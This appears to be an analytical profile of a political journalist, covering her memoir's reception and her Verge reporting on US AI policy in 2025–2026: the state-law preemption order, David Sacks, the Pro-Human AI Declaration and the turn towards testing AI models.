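The older conservative network looks sturdier. After what it called a blue wave in the 2026 midterms, the Leadership Institute was still training candidates and boasted that 87.5 per cent of the 108 graduates of one programme on the ballot had won re-election. (Incumbents usually win, and 87.5 per cent of 108 is ninety-four and a half people.)

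### Reception

The trade reviews were favourable. Publishers Weekly called the book "entertaining and insightful" and admired its portrait of conservatives as patient organisers. Kirkus gave it a starred review and called it a "fly-on-the-wall account of creeping fascism", though its reviewer thought the title "a touch misplaced" because the anecdotes do not quite make a diary. The reviewer also got the impression that Carlson did not believe much of what he said. Nguyen had told Joseph that Carlson's nationalism was authentic, so either the reviewer misread her or she is less sure in the book than she was in conversation.

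Ordinary readers were less enthusiastic. Mal Warwick on Books gave the memoir three stars out of five, likened it to a travelogue and complained that it contained no analysis. On Goodreads, 917 ratings average about 3.2 out of 5. Several readers there felt misled by the packaging because they had expected a MAGA insider, while Nguyen was an intern and junior reporter who left before MAGA existed. Their criticism of the packaging is fair, but it matters less to her argument, since a recruiting pipeline is meant to find interns and junior reporters.

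One Goodreads reviewer, who seems to sympathise with the right, objected that Nguyen's circle was a libertarian and paleoconservative fringe and that neither Carlson nor Frum represented mainstream conservatism. Another reader complained that Nguyen had never really left, citing the epilogue, which is an exchange with Carlson.

The right-of-centre endorsements that Nightbird Books reprints are from Miller, Farah and Matt Lewis, Nguyen's former colleague at the Daily Caller. All three were already critics of Trump, and publishers collect endorsements to sell books, so these show little about what people still inside the movement thought of the memoir.

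### How far she believed

Simon & Schuster describes The MAGA Diaries as the story of Nguyen "loving and leaving the conservative movement", but Nguyen writes that she was never a true believer. An apparently earlier version of the publisher's description, still on Goodreads, called her a "right-wing activist" at Claremont McKenna between 2008 and 2012 and placed her story "within the alt-right". She graduated in 2011, however, and nothing she has described doing amounts to alt-right activism. That version also said she drank margaritas with the first Breitbart writers, but a later version changed the drink to Mountain Dew.

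Nguyen had believed in a good many of the movement's ideas and never renounced all of them. She told TIME that most people who entered conservatism in the Tea Party years wanted to advance limited government, individual choice and personal liberty, and that this was "certainly why I gravitated towards it". Her other explanation, the paid internship, is consistent with this, since her ideas made her eligible for it and the money and mentoring brought her in. Her denial makes most sense as a statement about the movement and its political fights rather than its ideas.

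Nguyen was lukewarm, which supports her argument but not the publisher's. Simon & Schuster describes a machine that indoctrinates generations of young people, but in her account it mostly hired them, without checking very closely what they thought.

Some Goodreads readers could not tell from the book how her political thinking had changed. One concluded that she had moved away from the right simply because it was better for her career. That is unkind but close to the truth, because in interviews she describes breaking away over what conservative employers wanted her to write.

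## Technology and AI politics at The Verge

Nguyen started at The Verge, a technology news site, in the last week of February 2025 to cover the Trump administration, Elon Musk's role in it and the technology industry's embrace of MAGA. Editor-in-chief Nilay Patel described her in the site's announcement as "deeply sourced in the world of MAGA politics". The site had begun selling subscriptions two months earlier, and its publisher, Helen Havlak, expected her scoops to help attract more subscribers.

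In her last newsletter of 2025, *How Silicon Valley turned Trump into a fellow broligarch*, Nguyen summed up the thesis she had brought to the job: "Technology is transforming human behavior, and human behavior shapes politics." This claim is hard to dispute and too general to test. When The Verge hired her, she had made a bolder claim, that anyone who pressures the right tech billionaire "can change millions of voters' minds overnight". Her own reporting is evidence against the bolder claim. By November 2025, Trump and much of the technology industry had pushed for a ban on state AI laws, but she found that the Republican base still opposed it.

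Nguyen's weekly newsletter for subscribers, Regulator, began on 12 August 2025. It covers fights between large technology companies and government, "from the juicy palace intrigue to the devastating consequences", according to managing editor Kara Verlaney's announcement, reprinted in *The Verge has adds new newsletters* (Roush, 2025). In March 2026 The Verge's staff page still listed Nguyen as senior reporter in Washington, and she was writing for the site that May.

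### The leaked order on state AI laws

AI companies had long wanted federal preemption of state AI laws, which would stop states from passing or enforcing their own, but Congress was reluctant. In the summer of 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on such laws from Trump's budget bill, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025). In November, while negotiators were arguing over putting a similar ban into the annual defence bill, someone leaked a draft executive order that would have bypassed Congress.

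Nguyen was not the first to obtain a copy. Transformer, a publication about AI, printed the full draft and credited The Information, Reuters and Semafor with earlier reports on it. Her contribution was to work out who stood to gain. She reported in *David Sacks tried to kill state AI laws* that every agency with a task under the order would have had to consult David Sacks. Sacks, a billionaire venture capitalist, was Trump's special adviser on AI and crypto and had only provisional status as a government employee. The Attorney General would have had 30 days to set up a task force to sue states. The draft left out the offices that normally handle technical standards, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

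An unnamed "tech policy adviser close to the White House" told her that Sacks was also trying to fend off rivals inside the executive branch, including holdovers from the Biden administration and MAGA officials who distrusted technology companies. The adviser said of the draft, "I don't want to say it was a power grab", and preferred the word "consolidation". The next issue of Regulator was nevertheless titled *What the leaked AI executive order tells us about the Big Tech power grab*. A duty to consult Sacks is also weaker than a duty to get his approval, although he had such good access to Trump that the difference might not have mattered much.

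Nguyen also reasoned that someone in the White House must have hated Sacks enough to risk leaking the order, because officials leak much less in Trump's second term than they did in his first. She first called this a possibility and a few paragraphs later treated it as clear. But an official who simply disliked preemption also had enough reason to leak the order, which would have set the White House against Republican governors, including Ron DeSantis of Florida, during a negotiation in Congress.

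The most useful part of her coverage is an interview with Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who published a commentary that month, *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (2025). Bullock explained to her that a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, but can tell the Justice Department to sue states and tell agencies to look for grants to withhold from them. The draft put at risk money from the $42.45 billion federal broadband programme, and agencies would also have reviewed all their other discretionary grants, which total hundreds of billions of dollars. Bullock expected the draft's legal arguments to fail in court. But a state that won might still wait a long time for its money, and legislators who foresaw the delay might decide not to pass the law at all.

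The only named sources in her main report were Bullock and two people from the Alliance for Secure AI, a bipartisan advocacy group. She quoted no named supporter of the order. The White House press office refused to comment on the record and kept asking her to name her sources.

Trump was due to sign the order on Friday 21 November and didn't. The Verge's headline said the attempt "blew up in his face", meaning Sacks's, which turned out to be premature. Nguyen was more careful in the text, where she wrote that the administration had backed off "temporarily". In early December, in *The far right is mobilizing against Trump AI czar David Sacks*, she called some kind of order inevitable. She also reported that two people familiar with the White House thought Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, had the best chance of talking Trump out of it. (The same article has Virginians electing Abigail Spanberger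 to the House the month before. They elected her governor.)

If Wiles tried, she failed. Trump signed the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 11 December while Sacks watched. Nguyen and Richard Lawler wrote in *Trump signs AI executive order pushing to ban state laws* that it was "largely the same" as the draft. Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*, agreed and listed the differences. The main one is a set of exemptions for state laws on child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI. These apply only to the legislation the White House was to propose to Congress, so the government could still sue over such laws or withhold grants. At the signing, though, Sacks promised to leave child safety laws alone.

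### Sacks's case for one rulebook

Nguyen wrote much more about Sacks's influence than about his reasons. At the signing, Sacks said that state legislatures were considering more than 1,000 AI bills, had already passed over 100, and were "running in 50 different directions". Hendrix calls the 1,000 figure disputed. In a post that the brokerage Webull summarised, Sacks warned of "50 different AI models for 50 different states", which he said would hurt start-ups and let China get ahead.

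He also addressed conservatives who wanted their own states to protect them from biased AI, writing that such laws would have "limited effectiveness" because Democratic states like California have the most market power and the closest ties to AI development. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy site, quoted this with approval. He said a federal framework would still protect children, local communities and creators, and would guard against censorship.

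Sacks has a good point about start-ups, which can't easily afford lawyers for 50 sets of rules. But his argument about California weakens his argument about 50 models. If California has enough market power to shape AI for everyone, companies will build one model that satisfies California. Both arguments also support a national law on AI, but according to Nguyen, the industry had asked Congress to ban state laws without proposing a replacement.

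Congress rejected the ban for a second time in December by leaving it out of the defence bill. Steve Bannon, who was campaigning against preemption on his show War Room, told Axios that Sacks had "face-planted twice". Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, made a proposal closer to Sacks's description. Her *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* promoted her draft bill, which would set national rules and give AI companies a legal duty of care towards children.

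### The New Orleans meeting

The fight over preemption had put Bannon on the same side as progressive Democrats. Nguyen's best-known AI story of early 2026 was about an attempt to turn that kind of agreement into a movement. In *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, published in March, she reported that about 90 people had gathered at a Marriott in New Orleans in early January without knowing who else was coming. They included church leaders, conservative academics, trade unionists, MAGA commentators and progressives who had once urged Bernie Sanders to run for president. The invitations came from Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns on AI safety. On 4 March FLI released the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

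The attendance list was private, but several people agreed to talk to Nguyen. Joe Allen, a former War Room correspondent, said he was surprised by how quickly everyone agreed on points such as denying AI legal personhood. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, had missed the meeting but helped draft the text. She wanted a coalition broad enough to make lawmakers nervous. Nguyen also spoke to Anthony Aguirre and Emilia Javorsky of FLI, and to Alan Minsky of the Progressive Democrats of America.

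All five supported the project. Nguyen quoted nobody who objected to the declaration and nobody from an AI company, but she reported Javorsky's explanation that companies were deliberately left out because corporate interests tended to take over such meetings. By contrast, Sam Altman and Elon Musk were among those who endorsed the principles for AI research at FLI's 2017 Asilomar conference. Nguyen reported that at least 94 per cent of attendees approved every item in the new declaration, which is less remarkable because the organisers chose who attended.

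The organisers' account in Hardin (2026), *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, mostly agrees with Nguyen's. It gives no attendance figure, so the figure of 90 attendees depends on her reporting. It describes several drafting workshops before the coalition met in New Orleans to ratify the text. Nguyen mentioned an earlier meeting in Manhattan, but she called the declaration the "results" of the one in New Orleans, which overstates that meeting's role. She also listed a "Screen Writers Guild" among the supporters, whereas FLI lists the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

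Her description of the declaration as "five guidelines" is a more important problem. It has 33 principles under five headings, and some of the principles go much further than the headings suggest. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) would prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. It would also make executives criminally liable for AI that causes catastrophic harm. Nguyen mentioned neither demand, though it is more surprising that Bannon signed on to these than to a promise to protect children.

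The Verge corrected the article because FLI had wrongly told it that the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, had signed. The signatory was the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body. In a supplementary statement, the institute backed "the spirit" of the principles but asked for stronger bargaining rights and objected to the idea that AI adoption is inevitable.

Nguyen also reported on a poll, commissioned by FLI, that found between 69 and 80 per cent support for the principles. Hardin puts support for the most popular one at 83 per cent. The difference may come from how the pollsters grouped the questions. It matters little, because few people would tell a pollster that they oppose protecting children from exploitation by companies.

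By December 2026 the declaration had 908 individual signatories and the support of 313 organisations. The AI industry was absent at first, but the signatories now include Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who later ran Microsoft's AI division. Minsky had told Nguyen that he could foresee no political opposition from left or right, which was optimistic given that Trump had signed his order against state AI laws less than three months earlier.

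### Anthropic, Mythos and the turn towards testing

When the declaration came out, the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Nguyen and her colleague Hayden Field had reported on the dispute in February in *Inside Anthropic's existential negotiations with the Pentagon*. The Pentagon wanted a contract allowing "any lawful use", but Anthropic would not accept fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Two people familiar with the talks told them that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a former Uber executive, was behind the threat to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon made the designation official in March, and by the end of the month Anthropic was suing, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

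In early May, Nguyen tried to explain why the White House had become interested in testing AI models. Trump had repealed Joe Biden's AI safety orders and loosened export controls on chips, but was now considering a working group on oversight that might recommend formal government reviews. Nguyen wrote that the administration had "pulled a 180", a phrase that The Week's *AI: The White House's policy pivot* quoted. She attributed the change to Anthropic's new model Mythos, regulation in other countries, and Sacks's departure from the White House.

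There is good evidence that Mythos prompted the administration's shift on AI. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* cited a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had asked Anthropic not to give more people access to the model, apparently because it feared they would misuse the model's hacking abilities. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* also attributed the shift to a new model, though its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. In June the government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to its Mythos-class models. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) calls the month's measures an unprecedented expansion of federal oversight.

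Foreign regulation features less prominently in Trump's own explanations. When he discussed the testing order on 21 May, he described China as a competitor that America was beating and worried that the order would hinder that lead.

Events about two weeks later cast doubt on the third cause Nguyen proposed. Sacks had left his White House job, but he, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta all spoke to Trump in the day before he was due to sign an executive order on AI, and Trump postponed the signing. Technology executives were already travelling to Washington for the ceremony (Kahn, 2026). A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that Sacks "hated" the order too (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026).

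Trump signed a weaker version less than two weeks later, on 2 June (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). Under it, companies may volunteer advanced models for review 30 days before release, whereas the earlier version had allowed 90 days. Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the change a "game changer" in a post (MLex, 2026, *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'*). *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (Axios, 2026) credits Sacks with shortening the window and keeping the scheme voluntary when others wanted to make it compulsory. The order also rules out mandatory licensing, which is why *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) argues that "reversal" is the wrong word for it.

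In the second week of September, Anthropic reported that Iran had used its model to target American warships, and news broke of another cyberattack by a swarm of OpenAI agents. Hendrix (2026) wrote in *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* that these events looked like a crisis to many people. Hallas (2026) reported in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* that Trump largely dismissed the worries as fearmongering. Two days later, Hallas reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026) that Sacks had suggested someone "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose departure had set off the new calls for regulation.

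Yet on 29 September Trump signed voluntary commitments with AI companies. Reuters reported on 3 December that six of the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

So the administration moved towards oversight twice in 2026 while Sacks was advising against it or trying to limit it. His departure may have helped the May order reach a signing ceremony, but he could still weaken it from outside the administration. Nguyen's point about Mythos was better supported. Security officials' worries about the model pushed the administration towards oversight after years of warnings had failed to, and the September incidents probably had a similar effect.

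### Her opinions

Nguyen often mixes reporting and opinion in the same article, and sometimes in the same sentence. She reported the contents of the draft order and what her sources told her about it, but she also gave her opinion in a news article that the "broligarchy", meaning politically powerful tech billionaires, had made preemption "politically radioactive". She has also openly criticized Sacks. After The New York Times reported on his conflicts of interest, she called him an "erstwhile podcast bro", and The Verge ran her article on his defenders under the headline "Silicon Valley is rallying behind a guy who sucks".

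Her view of Trump changed during her first year at The Verge. She wrote in December 2025 that when she joined, she had expected him to represent the populist, anti-Big Tech anger that had helped return him to office. Instead, he was "all too happy to help [AI's] billionaire creators take over". Her expectation was already doubtful in February, because technology executives had attended his inauguration, Musk was cutting the federal workforce, and The Verge had hired her partly to cover the industry's embrace of MAGA. She seems to have found that the billionaires were better at persuading Trump than she had expected.

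Her main policy objection is to the industry's attempts to remove state laws without replacing them. She regards big donations and political action committees as "a normal way to play the political game". She lists harms that the industry rarely addresses, but gives no figures for them: lost jobs, psychological harm to users (especially the youngest), the environmental impact of data centres and the use of AI by hostile actors. She also mentions the "doomer" view that AI threatens human existence, but attributes it to others and doesn't say whether she agrees.

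She also has not said what a federal AI law should contain. The December column begins with a caller to a New York radio show who asked her whether Congress was working on laws about "digital twins", AI models that imitate human behaviour and do work people used to be paid for. Nguyen could not think of any, and the closest example she had was Colorado's law against bias in AI hiring decisions, which Trump had just singled out for criticism in his order.
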